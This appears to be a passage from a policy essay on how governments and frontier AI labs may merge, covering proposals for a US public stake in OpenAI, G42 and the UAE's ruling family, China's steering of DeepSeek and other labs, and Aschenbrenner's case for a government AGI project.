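Supporters of a public stake expect it to give citizens money and a say. President Trump promised that the public would become "very rich". If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, which Zuckerman considers possible once it is listed, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. A 50% stake would be worth about $1,500 per American. Norway's oil fund, the usual model for such schemes, holds more than $390,000 per citizen.

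Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI internally projects losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, so dividends might be a long way off. Any dividends the government received would normally go to the Treasury, and only Congress could decide to pass them on to citizens.

Whether a government shareholding gives the public a voice depends on who casts the votes. At Intel, the government promised to cast most of its votes with the board, so the public gained almost no voice. At US Steel, the public has a voice only through electing the president, who can use the veto without asking Congress. The Sanders bill goes further by including votes and board seats, though its fund would still need managers whom voters could hold to account.

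Critics worry more about what ownership would do to the government. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the possibility of regulatory conflicts. If the Commerce Department had owned 5% of Anthropic when it shut down two of the company's models in June, keeping them off would have reduced the value of its own shares. The Progressive Policy Institute made a similar argument about the chip payments, warning that officials who earn money from approved exports may judge the security risks less impartially. Zuckerman suspects this is part of the appeal for AI companies, because a government with a stake in their success might protect them from regulation and Chinese competition.

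A government shareholding gives officials a reason to favour particular companies, because it pays only if those companies do well. One could object that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and if that doesn't corrupt regulators, another 5% shouldn't either. The objection has some merit, but the tax applies to all companies, including any newcomer that takes business from OpenAI. If every leading lab contributed, as Altman suggests, officials would not be tempted to favour one of them over another, but they would still have a reason to favour the whole group over new competitors and free models.

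Regulators could also be too harsh on a company that refused to give up shares. An official who can delay a model's release and also ask for a stake could make the release depend on the stake, even if nobody says so. No evidence has emerged that officials did this to Anthropic in June, but the chip companies agreed to pay when they needed export licences.

The conflict of interest would be smaller if Congress gave the shares to an independent fund with no role in licensing, procurement or safety testing. Under the 2025 deals, however, the department that holds the Intel shares also issues export licences for chips, and the Pentagon is MP Materials' shareholder, lender and guaranteed customer.

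## G42 and the United Arab Emirates: a company run from inside a ruling family

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a brother of its president and the chairman of G42, the country's leading AI company. The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies, of which oil-rich Abu Dhabi is the largest. In Washington, the powers to fund an AI company, license its chips and judge whether it threatens national security are divided among different officials, although some of their roles now overlap. Tahnoon holds most of the equivalent powers in Abu Dhabi.

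### What G42 does

G42 began in Abu Dhabi in 2018 and has grown into a group of businesses. Core42 sells cloud computing, Khazna runs data centres, Presight sells data analysis to governments, and M42 runs hospitals and genetic testing. G42 doesn't publish a full list of its owners, but the known ones include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment companies, and two American firms, Microsoft and the private equity company Silver Lake.

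In 2023 G42 released Jais, an Arabic and English model developed with Abu Dhabi's AI university and the American chip maker Cerebras. In 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a small reasoning model built on an open model from China's Alibaba. Abu Dhabi's better-known Falcon models come from a separate government institute. None of these models competes with the newest American ones, so G42 is not a frontier lab. It matters because frontier labs need money, cheap electricity and permission to build very large data centres, and G42 has all three.

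Suspicions about G42's ties to the security services go back almost to its founding. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The Associated Press then found G42 listed as the sole shareholder of a company behind the app. ToTok's founders denied that it spied on anyone.

### One man's offices

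Tahnoon is also a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, and in 2023 he took charge of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund worth about $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's crypto venture, WSJ says* (2026). He also chairs MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, according to Startup Scene's *UAE Firm Acquires 49% Stake in Trump-Linked Crypto Firm World Liberty* (2026).

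The companies are tied to one another as well as to Tahnoon. Mubadala owns part of G42, and the two were the founding partners of MGX. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is MGX's vice-chairman. Tahnoon was also the first chairman of the council that Abu Dhabi created in 2024 to set its AI policy, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was one of its first members.

If G42 wants to build a data centre for a foreign lab, a fund that Tahnoon chairs can pay for it, and any security objections would go to him as national security adviser. No one else has to approve the project except, if it is large, his brother, the president.

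The president could remove Tahnoon from any of these posts. This is a real limit on Tahnoon's power, but it operates in private and depends on relations within one family. The UAE's closest equivalent to a parliament is the Federal National Council, which can only advise on laws. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members.

### The six questions

| Question | Who decides in the UAE | Limits from outside |
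|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to train? | G42's board and managers, under Tahnoon | US officials, through the supply of chips |
| Who holds the weights? | G42, though anyone can download Jais and K2 Think | American labs own the weights of any of their models that run in G42's data centres |
| Who decides on release? | G42 | None known |
| Who decides permitted uses? | G42 | US security conditions on who may use the chips |
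| Who appoints the leaders? | Tahnoon and the other owners, and ultimately the president | Microsoft has one seat on the board |
| Can either side leave? | No | G42 would lose its best chips if it broke with Washington |

These questions are easier to answer for G42 than for Anthropic or OpenAI, where they require going through contracts, export letters and court rulings to see which decisions have moved to the government. The UAE's most senior security official chairs G42's board, so he has a say in what the company trains, what it releases and who runs it. G42 can't leave the state, and the state has no comparable company to turn to. G42 is not a frontier lab, but it otherwise easily meets the definition of fusion.

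Outsiders don't know how often Tahnoon uses his authority. Peng Xiao runs the company from day to day, and a chairman who also oversees a trillion-dollar fund may have little interest in routine decisions, such as when to release an Arabic chatbot. But if he did object to a decision, it is hard to see who at G42 could overrule him.

"Sharing" decisions may also mean little when the same person is on both sides. The Pentagon and Anthropic exchanged draft clauses for months before they fell out in public. Tahnoon might settle a similar disagreement between the UAE's security services and its main AI company privately, and a court or newspaper would have no refusal to examine.

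### Chinese equipment and Microsoft's money

Although the ruling family controls G42, the company still depends on other countries. In its first years it worked closely with China. During the Covid pandemic it ran tests with the Chinese genetics company BGI and a vaccine trial with Sinopharm. It also used equipment from Huawei, which the United States regards as a security threat. American officials feared that advanced chips sold to G42, or the knowledge that came with them, would end up in China.

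G42 needed Nvidia's chips more than it needed Huawei's equipment. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware, saying, "We cannot work with both sides." G42's investment arm also sold its holdings in Chinese companies. The chairman of the House committee on China was not satisfied with G42's denials of improper links, and in January 2024 he still asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company.

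Three months later, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding security agreement, worked out with both governments, that included commitments to remove Chinese equipment and screen customers. Smith said Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

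In effect, the US government was using a private company to supervise another country's national champion. Microsoft had its own reasons to agree to this, including access to a rich market, but those reasons could also make it slow to report a valuable partner. The choice of London suggests that Microsoft did not want to depend on an Emirati court being willing to rule against the president's brother.

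### The campus and Stargate UAE

The partnership grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 would lead a consortium with American partners under a new technology agreement between the two governments.

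The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE. Under the plan announced that month, G42 builds the site while OpenAI and Oracle operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The name comes from OpenAI's American data centre venture, in which MGX was one of the first investors. If OpenAI serves customers from Abu Dhabi, copies of its weights will presumably be on machines in the UAE, although American companies would control those copies under the contracts.

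US approval of chip exports to G42 lagged behind the announcements. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the US and UAE governments were considering up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. The US Commerce Department first authorised chips for G42 under the new agreement six months later, in November. According to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), that approval covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. That many chips would use perhaps a tenth of Stargate UAE's planned power.

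The US Commerce Department also required safeguards. TradeArabia describes G42's "Regulated Technology Environment" as a set of compliance rules for the chips, based on US government guidelines. Xiao promised that G42 would match whatever it built at home with investment in the United States, so Washington would get money for American data centres as well as supervision of Emirati ones.

In October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due to start operating that year.

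### Licence-free chips, until April

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for selected buyers of advanced AI chips. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July without a public comment period. It exempts Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. It also exempts eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, for chips they receive in the UAE. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies the rule exempts.

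Unusually, their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. If the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The commerce secretary would decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

The rule doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves. Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, but it's unclear whether that would be enough. Moving its legal home to the United States would bring G42 more directly under American courts and regulators. Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, could still remain chairman, since a foreigner can chair an American company.

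The rule also approves Emirati agencies as a group but requires state-owned corporations to ask for approval individually. In Abu Dhabi, both may answer to the same person, so the distinction may make less sense there than it does in most countries.

Critics worry that Beijing could still get access to the computing power by renting it (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). A Chinese company could use a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet, perhaps through a customer registered elsewhere, without having to smuggle it out. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Commerce keeps export control staff in the UAE and can still block sales for forbidden uses.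 Outsiders can't easily judge whether G42 screens its customers well.

By late 2026, G42 had freer access to American chips than ever before, but its permission had an end date. Hancock reports that leading figures in both parties wanted Congress to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. In November, their campaign was strengthened by a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned less than two weeks later. The scandal did not involve G42, but it raised doubts about the Gulf's supply of chips.

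### Emirati money in American labs

Money also flows the other way. In March 2024 a Mubadala subsidiary agreed to buy nearly $500 million of Anthropic shares from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. MGX has since become a major investor in three competing labs. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the dates of its funding rounds in 2026:

| Lab | Funding round in 2026 | MGX's part |
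|---|---|---|
| xAI | $20 billion, January | Participant |
| Anthropic | $30 billion, February | Co-leader |
| OpenAI | $122 billion, March | Co-leader |
| Anthropic | $65 billion, May | Participant |

The figures are for whole rounds, and MGX's share of each was smaller. MGX bought more Anthropic shares when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. An MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on the Anthropic holding at about $20 billion (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). In October, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking money from MGX again, for a $30 billion round.

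MGX is not known to have a board seat or a veto at any of the three labs, so by the six questions its investments give it no say in their decisions. But MGX's board, which a national security adviser chairs, does get information about them. Varghese reports that the directors reviewed the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI in October, when the two rivals were preparing for possible listings.

MGX's influence probably depends most on the next funding round. A lab that expects to need tens of billions of dollars again in a year has a reason not to offend an investor who could provide much of it. Amodei had worried about this. In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, he wrote that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment despite his dislike of enriching dictators, and that he wanted the investment to be purely financial. He thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult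 principle to run a business on. A stock market listing should make Anthropic less dependent on any single investor.

### The Trump family's crypto company

Tahnoon also has a financial link to the family of the president whose administration controls G42's chips. President Trump's three sons are among the founders of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Tahnoon's representatives signed a contract to invest $500 million in the company, according to Weiss (2026). Eric Trump signed for World Liberty Financial. The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, received 49% of the company.

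World Liberty spokesman David Wachsman confirmed the stake after the Wall Street Journal revealed it in early 2026 (EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture*, 2026). Other details rest on the Journal's reporting from company documents and unnamed sources. G42 executives reportedly helped manage Aryam and took seats on World Liberty's board (Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm*). A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee repeats the claim that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities.

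MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and normally keeps the interest, so at a rate of 4%, $2 billion of tokens would earn it about $80 million a year while they stayed in circulation.

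The Block's *UAE 'spy sheikh' takes 49% stake in Trump family's bank venture* (August 2026) relayed a further Journal report that Tahnoon and his co-investors held 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank. A US banking regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

Critics allege that the money bought access to chips. The Center for American Progress' *How Trump's $500 Million UAE Crypto Deal Trades U.S. National Security* (2026) connects the January 2025 investment with the chip agreement that followed months later and calls it a betrayal. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July 2026 rule and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about it. World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). In November, nine months after the Emirati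 stake became public, Trump confirmed he co-owned the company but answered "I know nothing" when asked about the investment (IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm*, 2026).

No public document or testimony shows that anyone traded the investment for chips. The order of events is consistent with a bribe, but also with a policy that had other motives. In its rule, the Commerce Department cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran and Emirati investments in the United States, which it values at more than $1 trillion. The Biden administration had also begun licensing chips for the UAE before the crypto deal, although those licences were for Microsoft's data centres there and had tighter limits.

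The officials who decide whether G42 gets chips work for a president whose family is in business with G42's chairman. That is a conflict of interest even without proof of a bribe. The officials may decide honestly, but they know that a refusal would hurt his family's business partner.

### How much carries over

G42 is poor evidence about how likely US labs are to merge with the national security state. Members of Abu Dhabi's ruling family also head the emirate's state funds and largest companies, so G42 was part of the family's system from the start. The US government would have to merge with independent companies that already have powerful shareholders, outspoken staff and lawyers who have beaten it in court.

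The case is more useful for showing what fusion looks like without those obstacles. Judge Lin could block the penalties against Anthropic because the company was separate from the government and could sue it. G42 is very unlikely to sue a government that includes its own chairman. Staff protests are also less likely, because many workers in the UAE are foreigners whose right to live there depends on their jobs.

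The G42 case also suggests that personal ties can give a government control over a company without a law or a takeover. The UAE did not have to nationalize G42 or give its security services a formal veto. The nearest American parallel is probably President Trump's personal control of the golden share in US Steel.

The strongest check on G42 has come from abroad. G42 gave up its Chinese partners, accepted American inspection and may change its nationality because it cannot make or replace Nvidia's chips. A merged American project would be in a much stronger position. Most of its chips would come from Taiwan and the machines for making them from the Netherlands, but both governments rely on the United States for defence and would find it very hard to refuse to supply it.

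## China: directing AI companies without owning them

Private founders and investors own much of the equity in most of China's leading AI labs, but the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it controls, has many ways to influence what the labs do. Most of them have no equivalent of Sheikh Tahnoon, who oversees both a company and the security services. WireScreen (2026), a commercial data firm, called "Private or state-owned?" the wrong question after tracing the owners of five Chinese AI start-ups and finding a different mix of money from founders, technology companies and the state in each.

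War on the Rocks, an American security publication, describes Beijing's hold on technology companies as "not strictly command-and-control" but more opportunistic. Its example is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who publicly criticised China's financial regulators in 2020. Beijing then cancelled the $37 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. It disciplined both companies without nationalising either, and other founders could see what might happen if they defied the government.

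### Committees, small shares and registration

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members. At a private firm, this organisation doesn't formally run the business, but it gives the party a channel to managers and staff. After regulators closed ByteDance's popular joke app in 2018, the company's founder apologised and promised to strengthen party work there. The influence of party organisations on recent AI models is harder to trace, because neither the party nor the companies publish what these organisations discuss.

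The state also buys small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. These holdings resemble the American golden share in US Steel, but their main purpose has been to supervise media and internet content.

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model made it famous in early 2025, raised 50 billion yuan in June 2026, in its first funding round to include outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion yuan of that himself (Jiang, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages (The Business Times, *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026).

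东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports from company records that a state AI fund directly owns about 0.28% of DeepSeek. According to a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), the fund is the only outside investor with a vote, and it can vote only on matters involving compute. Tencent's indirect stake is roughly ten times as large and carries no vote. DeepSeek had not confirmed these terms, according to the commentary, and it is unclear whether the fund could block a decision or only vote on it.

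A say over compute would fit one explanation of the investment. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* argues that Beijing wants to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the country's AI supply chain, not just support a national champion. More state money arrived in the autumn, when the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom joined DeepSeek's second funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Its figures imply that China Mobile indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek, more than the AI fund does, but the figures don't show that China Mobile gained any control.

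Model registration gives officials more regular influence over AI companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register them. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes requirements to build filters for prohibited content into the models. It also cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions, evaded them or repeated the state's position.

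### Chips and government customers

Officials can also influence which chips a lab uses. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, China's main rival to Nvidia. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. If that account is right, officials persuaded DeepSeek to try domestic chips but let it change course when they didn't work for training.

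Beijing is also increasing the supply of compute it can direct. The Cairo Review describes a push for large state-owned companies to invest in computing, and says the latest five-year plan includes government purchases of compute and a national system to monitor and dispatch it. A lab that rents much of its capacity from such a system would have to consider official priorities before starting a large training run.

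As a customer, the state has less control over labs that give their models away. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's technology to help with office work. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a local government can use them without paying the company or asking for its help. Procurement gives officials more influence over a lab such as Zhipu (Z.ai), which sells customised systems to institutions.

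### Permission to travel and to sell abroad

Beijing had long restricted foreign travel by people in state companies and sensitive research. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek also needed official approval to go abroad. By September, some of their spouses and children needed approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. The limits are not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover. New exit rules that took effect on 15 September also let officials stop people who break technology export rules from leaving the country if the violation could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

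Companies also face limits. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, even though the company had moved abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. The ideas included making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

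The draft controls that Beijing published on 16 October were narrower than those discussions suggested. They covered 23 AI technologies but left out access through websites, apps and other online services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreigner could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a company might need permission to install a controlled model on servers abroad. Washington took almost the opposite approach in June, when the Commerce Department treated foreigners' online use of Anthropic's models as an export.

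The strictest of China's proposed controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to a state media report (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). Open releases would get an automatic licence. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). The consultation on the proposed rules closed on 15 November, so the final rules may differ.

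### Why Beijing has little need to seize a lab

A government usually nationalizes a company to get something it can't get otherwise. Beijing can already delay a lab's product, influence its chip supply, keep its researchers in the country and punish its founder. The Cairo Review therefore calls this "state steering" rather than nationalization, and predicts that Beijing will try tighter licensing, compulsory government access and partnerships with state-owned companies before it formally takes over a lab.

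Seizing a lab could also damage what Beijing wanted to acquire. China's labs compete fiercely for researchers and depend on risk-taking founders and on developers worldwide who test and improve open models. A state manager who had to clear each experiment with several ministries would probably work more slowly than Liang does. Good researchers could resign or do the minimum, even if travel limits stopped them from joining a foreign lab. Chinese policy documents emphasise better pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests officials recognise the problem.

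A law to promote the private economy, which took effect in May 2025, also promises that private companies can keep operating alongside state ones. This is modest evidence that they will stay private, since the party can change its mind and no Chinese court is likely to stop it. The commercial incentive probably protects them better, because Beijing wants AI used throughout industry and public services, and competition has been producing cheap models for that purpose.

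### What could bring consolidation

Those reasons would matter less in a crisis. The Cairo Review lists several events that might lead Beijing to take harder measures, including a lab becoming indispensable but resisting guidance, a serious cyber or biological incident, and a military confrontation over Taiwan. It says that perhaps the most important would be an American or allied lab crossing a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.

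A US national project could have a similar effect even before it produced anything. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and several competing companies split the supply. If five labs had 50,000 suitable chips each and a new model needed 200,000, none of them could train it alone, but a joint project could. In the AI 2027 scenario, Beijing merges its labs in much this way.

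However, the state could pool chips without taking over the companies. It could also put researchers from several labs into a consortium and leave the labs' consumer businesses alone. Combining chips from different data centres that run different software would be difficult. China's nuclear weapons programme shows that Beijing can concentrate people and money on one goal, but the scientists it gathered already worked for the state, whereas many of today's best AI engineers work for private companies.

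Falling behind might not make Beijing tighten its control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a cycle in which the party favours growth and flexible rules when it feels technologically weak, and reasserts control when it feels strong. If that pattern holds, Beijing might respond to an American breakthrough by giving China's labs more freedom. But Beijing tightened its travel and export measures in 2026 while American companies were still ahead, which fits the pattern poorly. Fear of losing technology may now influence Beijing's policy as much as confidence does.

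### How far the labs work for the military

Military–civil fusion is China's policy of getting civilian and military organisations to share technology, people and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. It is broader than lab–state fusion, because a university can take part by selling the army one piece of software, even if the two make no major decisions together.

In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled an autonomous military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Reuters later found about a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the military is interested in the model, but weaker evidence that the company helped, because a military can use an open model without its developer's involvement. For example, Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had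 built a military chatbot on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta.

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and provided services to military research institutes, but gave no details of the services. The official also said that procurement records for the army and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times, but Reuters could not verify those records. The US Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu denied.

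The Cairo Review, by contrast, finds "no evidence" that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex, as Anthropic and OpenAI have in the American one. Taken literally, that is too strong, because some evidence exists, but the Review could still be right that the labs aren't deeply involved. The public record of American labs' military work is much fuller, but China publishes far less about its secret programmes, so the lack of comparable evidence is a poor guide to how much military work Chinese labs do.

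### What DeepSeek still decides

Liang appears to choose what DeepSeek trains. Jiang reports that Liang told investors the company was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent. The state fund reportedly has a vote on compute, which could limit his choices. DeepSeek also holds its own weights, but it has published many of them, and the state, like anyone else, can download those.

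DeepSeek decides when a model is ready, but officials can hold up its launch to the Chinese public or its transfer abroad. Officials also set the limits on political content, while the company decides most other uses. Liang controls the votes that normally decide who runs the company, but what happened to Jack Ma suggests that Liang will keep this power only as long as the party tolerates him.

DeepSeek can't easily leave China, but Beijing could turn to Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu or another lab if it fell out with DeepSeek. The arrangement falls short of fusion because one right is clearly shared, another is partly shared, and only one side is unable to leave. The officials involved also come mostly from civilian bodies, although this matters less in China, where the party directs both the ministries and the army. DeepSeek is therefore more independent than G42 in its daily decisions. But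 it would be much less able than Anthropic to resist if officials wanted more from it, because it could not expect a judge to rule against them as Judge Lin did.

### How each side's suspicion feeds the other's

The travel limits, the state money in DeepSeek and the army's use of DeepSeek's models can lead American officials to conclude that Chinese labs are effectively part of the state. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's engineers at the NSA and the Pentagon's attempt to override the company's red lines as proof that Washington won't let private values stand in the way of national security once AI becomes strategically important. Both accounts are partly true, but they understate the labs' own commercial aims and their disputes with officials.

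Chinese authorities fear that Washington could use Mythos against Chinese networks, according to The Straits Times, and the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 has argued that China needs an equivalent. If a Chinese lab builds one and restricts it to approved users, American officials will have another reason to treat that lab as part of the Chinese state and to bring American labs closer to their own government. Each government also accuses the other side of stealing AI capabilities (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026), which gives both grounds to restrict researchers and foreign partners.

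This can continue even if neither the US nor China wants a merger. One country's defensive measures can look to the other like preparation for an attack, and a lab that refuses to help its own government may appear to be helping the rival. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body for AI safety that could include China. In September 2026 the two governments set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. These could help officials tell an accident from an attack, but they don't let either side inspect what the other's labs do for its military.

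## The argument that fusion is likelier than corporate independence, premise by premise

Unlike G42 and DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic did not grow up under a government that could already direct them, so anyone who expects Washington to absorb them has to explain what will change. The best-known explanation is still Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*. He found it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and predicted a government AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. He meant this mainly as a forecast rather than a recommendation.

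The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. He says he was fired for asking outsiders to comment on a safety document. The fund gave him a reason to stress how important AI would become, but no obvious reason to predict that the state would take charge of it.

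With some additions from later writers, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI will matter decisively for national security.
2. Governments will see this in time.
3. States have the power to coerce a lab, and can use it before the lab is able to resist.
4. Labs need what states supply: protection from spies, electricity, land, chips and legal cover.
5. States will therefore draw the labs in before any of them breaks free.

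The project Aschenbrenner describes would be a fusion of labs and state even without state ownership, because he expects the leading labs to merge and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government that the labs join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

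### Does frontier AI decide who is secure?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Nobody can test either claim yet, and the evidence from 2026 is less dramatic. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

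Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. According to the Cairo Review, he says that the company's chips run video games and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang is not neutral, because he would lose customers if governments treated chips as weapons. But he is right that most uses of AI are civilian. This makes absorbing the labs more disruptive than keeping the atomic bomb out of private hands, which the US government could do without affecting shops or hospitals.

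The bomb may also be a poor guide to how states control technology. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that most military technologies don't resemble the bomb. It considers which hard steps in building AGI Washington could stop Beijing from repeating. The software that helps a model work through a task is a weak candidate, because a few engineers at the author's start-up built a good version in a few months. Chips and enormous data centres look more promising, and a government can restrict those without merging any labs.

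These objections don't refute the weaker claim that frontier AI matters a great deal for security. That claim is enough to explain why governments want influence over labs, but not why they would accept the cost and disruption of a merger. To accept those, officials would have to believe something close to what Aschenbrenner believes.

### Will officials notice in time?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy in responding to AI, and then to act on an extraordinary scale. His main analogy is Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

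His other analogy, the atomic bomb, is less comforting. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939. The government formed a committee, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 (about $135,000 today). British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter. Despite the delay, the United States built the bomb first because nobody else was close.

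Officials have noticed frontier AI. Aschenbrenner predicted that "genuinely terrifying" demonstrations, perhaps of a model hacking critical systems, would change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and Mythos came fairly close to that. The president's AI task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

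Government attention doesn't guarantee a coherent response. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them they could disregard the order for now. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) describes lawmakers attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. A government this inconsistent can frighten a lab, but it would need to be more consistent to run a merged project.

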